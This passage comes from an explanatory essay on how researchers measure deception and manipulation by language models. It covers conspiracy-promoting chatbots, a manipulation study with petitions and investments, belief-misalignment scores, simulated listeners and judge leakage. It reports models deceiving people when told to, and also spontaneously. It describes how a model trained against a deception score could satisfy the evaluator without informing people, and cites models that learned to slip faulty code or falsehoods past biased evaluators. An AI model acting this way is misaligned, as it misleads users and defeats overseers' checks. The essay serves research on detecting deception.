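After the second rating, the researchers told participants in the conspiracy-promoting group that the AI had probably given them false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to about 6 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3 points below. These corrections came within minutes and made it obvious which answer the researchers considered right, so some participants may have lowered their ratings more than their beliefs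 had changed. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone in this group before they left, so the studies can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory and belief in it fell. In the other conversations, the model still had 64% of its usual effect, although only about 6% of its supporting claims in that study were clearly false. It selected suggestive facts and left out the context, much as the buyer in Rogers and colleagues' experiment did by talking about past residential projects.

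Costello and colleagues also asked participants who talked to the four newest models to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. The share willing to post in favour rose by about 9 points when Claude or Grok promoted the theory and by 4 when Gemini did, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Yet these three models had changed private belief about as much when promoting a theory as when arguing against it. People may be more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim in public than about believing it. However, the study measured only what people intended to do, since nobody published anything.

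### Petitions, investments and supplements

The largest of these studies gave participants a chance to act. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious health supplements, and gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after receiving information.

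A third of participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions were either to use specific manipulative techniques (the "manipulative" instructions) or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation (the "plain" instructions).

Afterwards, participants could sign a petition, ask to consult an adviser, or give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. They believed these choices were real until the researchers explained the study at the end. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The rows for changed sides include only people who began on the side opposite to the one the model or cards supported.

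| Outcome | Manipulative instructions | Plain instructions | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Funds:** changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Supplements:** changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
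| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In all three areas, ratings changed without a clear change in action. Talking to the model changed far more people's views on policy than the cards did, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. The model almost doubled the share of people who changed their preferred fund, but the increase in requests for financial advice was not statistically significant either. With supplements, the manipulative instructions changed more preferences than the cards did, but neither action became clearly more common.

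Beliefs and choices often diverge, as they do in economic games, but part of the gap here comes from how the policy study counted actions. It counted only donations to organisations on the model's side, and fewer than half of the participants began on the opposite side. Assuming that nobody who began on the model's side left it, about 77% of those who received the manipulative version ended up there, compared with 69% of those who read the cards. If the manipulative version did not change how willing people on each side were to donate, the share donating would have risen from 12% to between 13% and 14%. A study with about 1,200 people in each group could easily miss a difference that small.

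The count is even less informative for supplements, because participants could order a trial of whichever one they finally chose. The model could have switched everyone from one supplement to the other without changing the number of orders. Similarly, participants invested their bonus in their final plan, whichever fund it favoured. The rise from 52% to about 60% shows that people were more willing to invest in their plan after talking to the model, but not that they followed its advice.

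The cards also make the model's effect look smaller than it would in a comparison with no information, because they were one-sided too. This matters most for supplements, where the cards were written as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. The plain instructions were no better than those cards at changing people's preferences, but they might still have been better than no information.

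The relation between ratings and actions also varied by country. Participants in India were less likely than those in the other two countries to become more convinced of a view they already held about a policy or supplement, but more likely to sign up for something or give up money. Using the same rate to predict actions from beliefs in all three countries would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

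### Manipulative wording and its effects

For the policy conversations only, Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to judge how often the model used eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8% under the plain ones.

The model was therefore more than three times as likely to use a manipulative cue under the first set of instructions, but its effects on people were nearly the same. The share who changed sides was 49% against 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who already leaned the model's way or had no view, 56% and 55% became much more convinced. Almost identical proportions signed a petition or donated. The first version would score as far more manipulative on a metric based on wording, but the two would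 score about the same on a metric based on results.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show that these cues affected persuasion, since the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. To find out whether a cue works, researchers would have to add it to some conversations at random.

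The judge adds some uncertainty, because it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with ordinary readers on only 57% of a set of harder cases. Judging errors would make the relationship between individual cues and changes in belief harder to detect, but they are unlikely to explain why such a large difference in cue frequency produced almost no difference in results.

The instructions did matter in the other two areas. With supplements, 55% of people changed sides under the manipulative instructions and 41% under the plain ones. With funds, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preferences (49% against 42%). Since the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, we can't tell whether manipulative wording was responsible. The plain version may have been less persuasive because it had to avoid deception, or because it repeated itself.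 Participants found the model especially repetitive when it discussed supplements.

Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern for false statements. When the newest models promoted conspiracy theories, 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Belief rose by an average of 23, 21 and 16 points respectively, so the model with the lowest rate of false claims had the largest effect. This doesn't show that false claims make a model less persuasive, because there were only three models and they also differed in how often they followed the instructions. But it would be a mistake to use their rates of false claims to rank how much they misled people.

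The wording still matters. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it tries to get around a person's reasoning. Someone who pressures a grieving relative to sign a contract has done something wrong even if the relative refuses. A count of cues can capture that wrong, but it can't replace a measure of what people came to believe.

### Influence and error

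The Google DeepMind study measured influence, so its results are not rates of deception. There is no true value *t* for whether a government should replace farm subsidies with cash payments. A person's preference between two supplements depends on how much they mind feeling groggy in the morning, and the best division of money between two funds depends on how much risk the investor is willing to take. A person who changes their mind about any of these after talking to a model may have been manipulated or may have heard a good argument that was new to them.

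Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge both factual claims and opinions before and after reading a response from an AI. They recorded whether people switched sides and how far their ratings moved. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved ratings but made fewer people switch sides. These measures of influence work for both facts and opinions, but researchers can check whether a change was an improvement only for factual claims.

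Influence itself can be hard to measure. Participants in this experiment could not leave the slider at 50%, so someone with no view had to start slightly on one side, and a tiny movement could then count as a switch. Surprisingly many people also moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. Someone who misreads a response and becomes less accurate has been misled in the sense used here, but counting only people who moved towards the AI would miss them.

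A researcher can't work out the errors from the amount of influence either. Suppose one of two options is correct, and a model argues to each person for an option chosen at random, moving everyone 20 points towards the option they hear argued. Half of the people become 20 points more accurate and half become 20 points less accurate, so the average influence is 20 points but the average deception score is zero. Something close to this happened to the accuracy of Jones and colleagues' students on their fifth question.

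But questions of preference usually involve questions of fact, which researchers can ask about separately. Participants in the United States read that a $1,000 investment might lose about $20 in a bad year in the safer fund and $250 or more in the riskier one. After the conversation, a researcher could ask how much each fund might lose. If the model had led someone to answer $50 for the riskier fund, it would have misled them, even if they had kept all their money in the safer one. Someone who remembered both figures correctly and still moved their savings into the riskier fund might regret it later, but their answers would not suggest that the model had misled them about the possible losses.

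## Deception scores computed from simulated listeners

Researchers who test or train a language model on thousands of conversations can't put a person in every one, so they use a simulated listener, which may be a formula or another language model. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, whose house-showing study introduced belief misalignment, use both.

### The naive listener

The simplest simulated listener assumes that the speaker is honest but occasionally mistaken, so that whatever the speaker states about a fact is right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the listener's belief in a fact is *b* and the speaker states that the fact is true, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

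*b*(1 − ε) / [*b*(1 − ε) + (1 − *b*)ε].

The statement multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε = 0.1. When told that the basement stays dry, a buyer with no view about it goes from a probability of 0.50 that this is true to 0.90, and one who began at 0.70 goes to 0.95. Even a buyer who has noticed the tide mark on the wall and starts at 0.05 rises to 0.32.

This listener is naive because it never considers what the speaker stands to gain. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) allows the listener to hold any theory of the speaker, including a suspicious one, but suggests that people in real life usually don't think anyone is deceiving them. In Gneezy's game, about four-fifths of the receivers followed the message they got.

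The formula counts a repeated claim as new evidence. If the seller says twice that the basement stays dry, the odds rise ninefold each time and the buyer's belief goes from 0.50 to 0.99, as if two separate people had vouched for it. Silence has no effect, so the buyer doesn't become suspicious when the seller avoids a question. Jin and colleagues found a less extreme version of this mistake in people.

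Palters don't fit the model, because the speaker can only state a fact correctly, state it wrongly or leave it out. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether "it's bone dry", said in August, counts as a claim about the whole year. True statements can also mislead through the listener's assumptions. In an example from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, a seller truthfully mentions many bathrooms and the buyer wrongly infers many bedrooms. They excluded such linked facts because human annotators would have found them hard to judge, so their study omits one of the main ways people mislead each other without lying.

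### Deception as a loss to the listener

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues measured deception by what the listener loses, which they called regret:

regret = expected reward from acting on the earlier beliefs − expected reward from acting on the later beliefs.

The reward can be a practical result, such as finding a suitable house, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. A positive regret means the listener would have done better if they had never met the speaker. Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but they call a speaker deceptive in the text when the listener ends up worse off.

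To see whether this matched ordinary ideas of deception, the researchers had 50 people rate the deceptiveness of conversations from 1 to 5, with ten conversations from each of three settings. A language model turned the formal speaker's moves into sentences, so the researchers knew exactly what the speaker had asserted. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings.

| Setting | Loss of reward | Loss of accuracy | Both combined | GPT-4's own judgment |
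|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Loss of accuracy tracked people's ratings better than loss of reward did, but the relationship was strong only in the house setting. The combined measure has a built-in advantage because its weights were fitted to those ratings by regression.

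### Deceptive regret and belief misalignment

The 2025 study keeps the word "regret" but changes its meaning. "Deceptive regret" is now the average amount by which each message moves the listener's beliefs, in whatever direction:

deceptive regret = (1/*n*) × sum over messages of the total change in the listener's beliefs,

where *n* is the number of messages from the speaker. Belief misalignment is the before-and-after score from the first section, divided by the same number:

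belief misalignment = (1/*n*) × [total distance from the truth at the end − total distance at the start].

One house in the study is small, has a garage, is on a noisy street, has a basement and lacks a backyard. The truth values for "it is big", "it has a garage", "it is quiet", "it has a basement" and "it has a backyard" are therefore (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). In an invented conversation about this house, the buyer's belief in each statement starts at 0.5, and the seller sends three messages, the last slightly hedged.

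| Fact | What the seller does | Belief | Size of change | Change in distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | Says so, falsely | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Garage | Says so, truthfully | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Quiet | Says "fairly quiet", falsely | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Basement | Leaves it out | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Backyard | Leaves it out | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | +0.3 |

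The total distance from the truth rises from 2.5 to 2.8, so belief misalignment is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The two false statements added 0.7 to the distance, and the remark about the garage removed 0.4. Without that remark, the score would have been 0.7/2 = 0.35.

Deceptive regret is 1.1/3, or about 0.37. If the seller had told the truth in all three messages and the buyer had moved just as far the other way, deceptive regret would still be 0.37, but belief misalignment would be −0.37. Deceptive regret measures how much the speaker influences the listener, so a good teacher also gets a high score.

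Dividing by the number of messages moves the scores of long conversations closer to zero. If the dishonest seller adds seven messages about the kitchen that don't change the buyer's beliefs about the five facts, the score falls from 0.1 to 0.03. For the honest seller, the same padding moves the score from −0.37 to −0.11, which looks worse. With five facts, the score can't exceed 1.67 in a three-message conversation or 0.5 in a ten-message one. A per-message average is useful for measuring how misleading a typical remark is, but a buyer who signs one contract is affected by the total.

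Only the first and last readings count, because the changes in between cancel out. A seller could lie until the buyer commits, confess in the final message, and score zero. The study's project page, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead describes the discrepancy between the listener's belief and the truth "over all time-steps". Averaging that discrepancy would include the effect of lies told before a late confession, but it would also count whatever the listener didn't know at the start against the speaker. The paper's appendix uses a third version, in which a laptop salesman scores 0.6 for leaving a customer wrong about three facts out of five. That score is the number of errors divided by the number of facts, and the number of messages the salesman sends, seven, doesn't enter the calculation.

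### What the study found

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models in four kinds of conversation. Besides the house seller, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two players bargained over books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other valued each item. The models came from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, all now several generations old. They produced about 24,500 conversations. The researchers instructed the speaker to lie, to be honest or to succeed by any means, or gave it no instruction about honesty. The paper dates from October 2025. A later version, retitled *Deception in Dialogue*, is listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference and has the same figures in its abstract.

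The best-known of those figures is the share of turns in which models deceive without being instructed to, about 26%. That number seems to come from an utterance-based metric, in which a judge model classified each message as meant to deceive or not. The metric's averages for the four tasks (0.36, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.40) have a mean of 0.26.

Belief misalignment averaged 0.41 under default instructions, but the scores had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the listener was misled. Abdulhai and colleagues report that raw scores in the house task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If they mapped that range evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score 0.67. If they mapped the full theoretical range, it would score 0.5. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.20 and 0.49 in the house task under default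 instructions, so in either case they left the buyer closer to the truth than before. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at 0.67. The abstract describes models trained with human feedback as deceiving "at a rate of 43%", but this figure is also a rescaled distance rather than a rate.

A simple way to check any deception score is to see whether it goes up when the speaker is told to lie. The table shows how many models scored higher when told to lie than when told to be honest, based on the figures in the appendix.

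| Task | Higher when told to lie | Equal | Lower when told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nutrition | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Charity | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bargaining | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 2 | 13 |

This is not much better than tossing a coin. In the house task, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the house conversations were split evenly, there would be about 235 for each model and instruction, enough to estimate an average to within two or three hundredths.

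Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest add so many disclaimers that they confuse the listener. Safety training could explain why telling a model to lie has no effect, but not why telling it to be honest produces a worse score. The disclaimers might explain the worse score, but so might a fault in the score itself, which depends on measuring the listener's beliefs correctly.

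### What the human ratings validate

The main evidence for the score is that it agrees with human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 annotators rate 15 conversations from each task on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive), then compared those ratings with five automatic scores.

| Score | How a language model produces it | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | Rates each message from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
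| Falsehood count | Says whether each message is deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Says whether each message is meant to deceive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | Guesses the listener's beliefs, to measure how far they moved | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Guesses the listener's beliefs, to compare them with the truth | 0.788 |

With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.87 for the best score and 0.60 to 0.84 for the runner-up. Because both scores come from the same conversations, the comparison between them is more precise than these intervals suggest, but the difference would be statistically significant only if the scores were very highly correlated (about 0.95). The best score's lead over the deception rating is more likely to be real.

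Deceptive regret did surprisingly well. Because it doesn't distinguish honest, informative speakers from deceptive ones, it should do badly on any sample with many honest, informative speakers. Perhaps the 60 conversations contained few of them. Or the annotators may have been responding to something that correlates with both scores, such as how hard the speaker was pushing.

The annotators rated how deceptive each conversation was, but no person played the buyer and said afterwards whether the house had a garage. The correlation therefore shows that the score predicts an onlooker's opinion of the speaker, which may depend on the speaker's apparent motives and manner as well as on whether the buyer seems misled.

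*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, has the same gap. It reports that its language model judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can replace the annotators, but both assessed what the speaker did rather than what a listener believed. To validate a belief score, researchers have to compare the simulated listener's belief changes with those of people who received the same messages.

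### Whose beliefs the score contains

Each scored conversation uses up to three language models, with one playing the seller, one the buyer and a third acting as judge. The formula uses the listener's beliefs, but the appendix shows that the judge supplies them by giving its "best guess" at what the buyer believes. The score therefore depends on one model's estimate of the beliefs of another model that is playing a person.

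The judge has to answer with a single whole number, and the beliefs in the published examples are all 0 or 1. There are finer ways to ask a language model for a probability, but here an undecided buyer has to be recorded as a yes or a no, which can change the score a good deal. In the worked example, the correct score was 0.1. If the judge records every 0.5 as 0, the distance from the truth goes from 2 to 3 and the score is 0.33. If the judge records every 0.5 as 1, the distance is 3 at both times and the score is zero.

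Abdulhai and colleagues print several conversations with the beliefs that the judge inferred from them, and use one to show that belief misalignment detects omission. In it, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya but never admits that the charity has yet to help 100 children. The conversation scores 0.25, with the explanation that the donor was led to believe the charity had already helped 100 children.

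In the printed readings, however, the donor believed that from the start, so the omission changed nothing and didn't add to the score, as expected when the baseline is the earlier belief. The whole 0.25 comes from two changes in the final reading. The donor supposedly came to think that the charity had high administrative costs, which nobody had mentioned, and stopped believing in the kitchen, which the charity worker had described throughout.

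A second example has a similar problem. A patient tells a nutritionist that they want more protein but don't want to cut out carbohydrates, drink herbal tea or exercise. In this invented world, cutting out carbohydrates does boost energy, and Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of 0.33 to a hedged remark on that subject. But the patient's belief about carbohydrates had already dropped to 0 at the first reading after the start, well before the remark, and never changed again. That reading, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), is identical to the patient's list of preferences, so the judge may have recorded what the patient wanted instead of what they believed. The other half of the score comes from exercise, which the nutritionist had truthfully praised as one of the best ways to gain energy.

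These are only two conversations, and misprints could account for some of this. But Abdulhai and colleagues chose them to show the metric at its best, and in both the score is positive for reasons unrelated to the deception the paper describes. They acknowledge that the score would go wrong with a listener who misreads the speaker or overreacts to small cues, and reply that their listener is rational. The listener in the formula is rational by definition, but it is much less certain that a language model is.

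### When the judge knows the answers

According to the paper, the judge receives the true facts, which it needs to count falsehoods but not to guess what the buyer believes. It is unclear whether the judge can see the facts when it makes those guesses. If it can, they could influence the guesses.

If a leak pulls every guessed belief a fifth of the way towards the truth, both at the start and at the end, the score shrinks by a fifth. But the leak might be larger at the start, because the judge has little else to go on before anyone has spoken. In the worked example, the same leak at the start alone cuts the initial distance from 2.5 to 2.0 and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.27. A leak at the end alone cuts the final distance from 2.8 to 2.24 and lowers the score to −0.09.

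Zhang (2026) tested for this kind of leak in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In each scene, a character fails to hear or understand a remark about where an object is hidden, and a companion then asks about it. The language model speaking for the character can read the remark but should not use it. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place, so the rate at which a model mentions the twin's details shows how often it would be right by guessing. Eleven open-weight models used the remark 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when the character couldn't understand it, and 72 points more often when the character couldn't hear it.

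Five of six proprietary models rarely did this. But good behaviour could be fragile, because changing only the layout of the scene description took one open-weight model from 0 to 62 points. Most models answered correctly when Zhang asked them, out of character, what the character had perceived. This supports using a model as a judge, since a judge's task is closer to answering that question than to acting a part.

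Leaving the hidden information out of the prompt stopped the leak. A deception study can do the same by having a model guess the buyer's beliefs from the conversation alone, then using a few lines of ordinary code to compare the guesses with the truth. A researcher who has already built a judge that sees the true facts can test it by showing it the same conversation twice, with those facts reversed the second time. Its guesses about the buyer's beliefs should stay the same, because the buyer received the same words both times.

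This doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A judge will have learned that exercise is good for energy even if its prompt leaves this out, and it may attribute the same knowledge to the patient. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in simulated survey respondents, using obscure but real products and organisations paired with invented ones that had similar names. The prompt told the simulated respondent that it had never heard of the item. When asked, the respondent never reported knowing the real items, yet it rated those with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale. The effect is modest, and some of it may come from the real names sounding better. An invented house avoids the problem because no model was trained on information about it.

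### Training a model against the score

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model in the role of house seller, penalising high misalignment scores. The table shows the main results on conversations held back from training.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before this training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
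| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of them | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's 77.6% reduction in deception is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. The percentage means little because it depends on where the scale starts, which is also why 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. If 0 and 1 stand for raw scores of −1 and 0.5, the raw score fell from about −0.27 to −0.84. Both scores are negative, so the seller would have been informing the buyer before training and informing them about three times as much afterwards. If the scale had started at −2, the same improvement would have been a 33% reduction.

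The improvement may still be real. The easiest way to score well with a simulated listener is probably to state the facts plainly, which would inform a person too. The drop in task reward from 0.53 to 0.40 also suggests that the improvement is real, since a seller who admits that the street is noisy should expect to lose some visitors. Abdulhai and colleagues play down this drop.

The training and the test used the same score, so the results can't show how much of the improvement would hold with a human buyer. A model trained this way can find ways to satisfy the simulated listener without informing a person. It could spread a falsehood over more messages, or save the truth for the last one. It could say that the basement "responds to seasonal changes in the water table", which a language model would correctly read as flooding and a hurried buyer might take for a feature. The simulated reader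 in *Remembered as Brief* would be easy to satisfy in this way because it filled gaps in the text from its own knowledge.

Other training experiments give reason for concern. Wen and colleagues' model learned to get faulty programs past its evaluators. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Ward, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models with systematically biased evaluators. The models learned to produce falsehoods that exploited the bias, even though the training goal looked harmless.

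Researchers could learn more at little expense by having a different model read the listener's beliefs, or by testing the trained seller on houses with new combinations of facts to check whether it had learned to recite the old ones. A better test is to have people talk to the seller before and after its training, then ask them what they believe about the house.

### Estimating trust instead of belief

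Belief misalignment can be computed only when somebody knows the truth, which rules out most live conversations. In *OpenDeception*, Wu, Gao and colleagues wanted to warn users before any harm was done, so they estimated how much a user was coming to trust the AI. They used one model, IntentNet, to look for signs of deceptive intent in the AI's private reasoning, and another, TrustNet, to estimate from the user's replies how susceptible the user is.

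Human annotators agreed little with each other when they scored a user's trust. Wu, Gao and colleagues therefore had language models act out conversations under controlled conditions, assembled pairs of user replies from them, and trained TrustNet to tell which reply in a pair showed more trust, since comparisons are usually easier than absolute scores. TrustNet was right 77% of the time on the validation set, and IntentNet more than 93% of the time. If the validation set also consisted of pairs, guessing would have scored 50%.

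Those users were also simulated, so 77% is the rate at which TrustNet recognises trust simulated by language models. Comparisons also produce only a ranking, and no point on it corresponds to a belief of 0.8 or to being misled. Trust is also different from error. In Rogers and colleagues' experiment, an accurate measure of trust would have given similar readings for all three groups of land sellers, whether the buyer had told the truth, paltered or lied.

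That may be acceptable in a warning system, because its other half checks for bad intent. The *OpenDeception* abstract reports that most of the 14 models tested showed deceptive intent in over 90% of conversations where they had a goal. But an AI that is sincerely mistaken can also badly mislead a user, and neither half is designed to detect that.

Some newer studies measure an observable outcome instead of trust or belief. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an AI agent deals with customers who are owed something that the agent has an incentive to withhold. A preliminary question checks that the agent knows what it owes, so that an agent unaware of the debt isn't counted as deceptive. In seven of the eight settings, a lie counts as successful only if the customer fails to detect it and doesn't get what they were owed. Records show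 whether the customer got it, so no model has to estimate a probability. But the success rate covers only conversations that contain a lie, so it would miss an agent that talked a customer out of a refund using only true statements.

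## Reading a belief from a language model

The judge model behind the belief misalignment score recorded the buyer's beliefs only as yes or no, but a researcher can get a finer reading from a language model. Suppose a model plays a buyer who has just heard the seller say in August that the basement is "bone dry". The table lists five ways to find out how likely this buyer thinks it is that the basement stays dry all year, with invented results for each.

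| Method | Result | Reading | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | The model writes "0.75" | 0.75 | The number reflects whatever drives the model's other answers |
| Read the probability of "yes" | As its next word, the model gives "yes" 0.54 and "no" 0.06 | 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 | A likely word means a strong belief |
| Sample many answers and count | 97 of 100 answers are "yes" | 0.97 | Varied answers mean doubt |
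| Offer a bet | The model accepts a bet that gains 2 points if the basement stays dry and loses 1 if it floods | Above 0.33 | The model acts on the stated payoffs |
| Train a classifier on internal activity | The classifier's output is 0.30 | 0.30 | The pattern it learned elsewhere means the same thing here |

A stated number is the easiest to get, because any model can give one and can reason first. Reading the probability of "yes" requires access to the model's word probabilities. In the example, the remaining 0.40 belongs to other words, such as "probably", and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this the "unexpressed mass". Dividing by 0.60 discards it, so a buyer who would often have said "probably" counts as 90% sure. Whole sentences are hard to compare because longer ones get lower probabilities whatever they mean, as *If Probable,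 Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out.

Counting one-word answers over many runs gives roughly the same result as reading the probability of "yes", provided the software samples words at the model's own probabilities. Counting is more useful when the model reasons first, since its reasoning varies from run to run. With either method, a habit of naming the likelier outcome can look like a firm belief. A model with this habit that put the chance of a dry basement at 0.75 would answer "yes" every time it was asked whether the basement was dry.

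Offering several bets at different odds can narrow the range of probabilities that a single bet leaves open. The researcher can also present the same threshold in different ways. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses bets, insurance and the costs of errors. For example, insurance that costs $100 and pays $400 after a flood is worth buying for someone who thinks the chance of a flood is above 25%. A consistent model should therefore buy it whenever it would accept a bet on a flood with the same threshold.

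A researcher typically builds the classifier by recording the model's internal activity as it reads statements known to be true or false, then training a small program to tell the true ones from the false. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues, reports that such classifiers sometimes disagree with the model's own answers and tend to be more accurate. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests training several classifiers at once. If they disagree about a claim, the model may have no settled belief about it, or the classifiers may have learned the wrong patterns.

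### Whether the readings agree

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They then assumed that all 16 answers reflected a single hidden number, estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

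For the most capable models, the predictions ranked roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability kept over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the full set of answers. Weaker models did worse, and the wording of a decision affected them more. They often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the same decision under a stated probability threshold, so inferring beliefs from their bets would make the simulated buyer seem more doubtful than it was. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

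In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, which checks whether a model's decisions contain information about the truth that its stated probabilities leave out. A simulated buyer's offers would contain such information if the buyer repeatedly gave two houses the same probability of a dry basement but made an offer only on the one that turned out to be dry. Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions contained some additional information about the true diagnosis. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by only 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

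Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found much less agreement between models' probabilities and their bets. They asked seven models about 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and had them bet. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side favoured by its stated or word-based probability, and the GPT-4o models usually bet on the other side. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain this, since most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. Learning the market's odds doesn't explain it either, because an estimate that moves part of the way towards the market price stays on the same side of that price. The prompt may explain some of it, because the published Metaculus example illustrates only a bet on "yes" and some models may have copied it. The coin prompt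 illustrates bets on both sides.

The models were also older than Smolin and Wilder's best ones, and other studies of older models found similar gaps. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), only GPT-4o gave betting odds that were significantly related to its stated confidence. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model playing a shopper gave choice probabilities that differed markedly from those implied by its word probabilities. People's choices also follow their stated beliefs only loosely, but a model may still be a poor substitute for a person because it may be inconsistent in different cases.

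A model's stated belief may also depend on who can see it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models' stated confidence differed most from the numbers in their private reasoning when they made public bets, with a mismatch of about 20%. A simulated buyer might exaggerate its doubts in front of the seller while haggling, so asking about its beliefs outside the conversation is safer.

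Even a good reading may describe only one run of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Repeating only the final question would not reduce that half, so a researcher should repeat the reasoning as well.

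### Whether they obey the laws of probability

Suppose the simulated buyer gives a probability of 0.60 to "the basement stays dry" and 0.50 to "the basement floods". A gambler could sell the buyer a $1 bet on each statement, collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call this set of bets a Dutch book. The inconsistency also affects a deception score. If the basement floods and both beliefs were 0.50 before the conversation, the score is +0.10 when measured with the first statement and zero when measured with the second.

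In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. In the basement example, this profit would be 5 cents per dollar staked. In their main test, which asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, it ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents is like the profit from betting against a model that gives a dry basement a probability of 0.70 and a flood a probability of 0.70.

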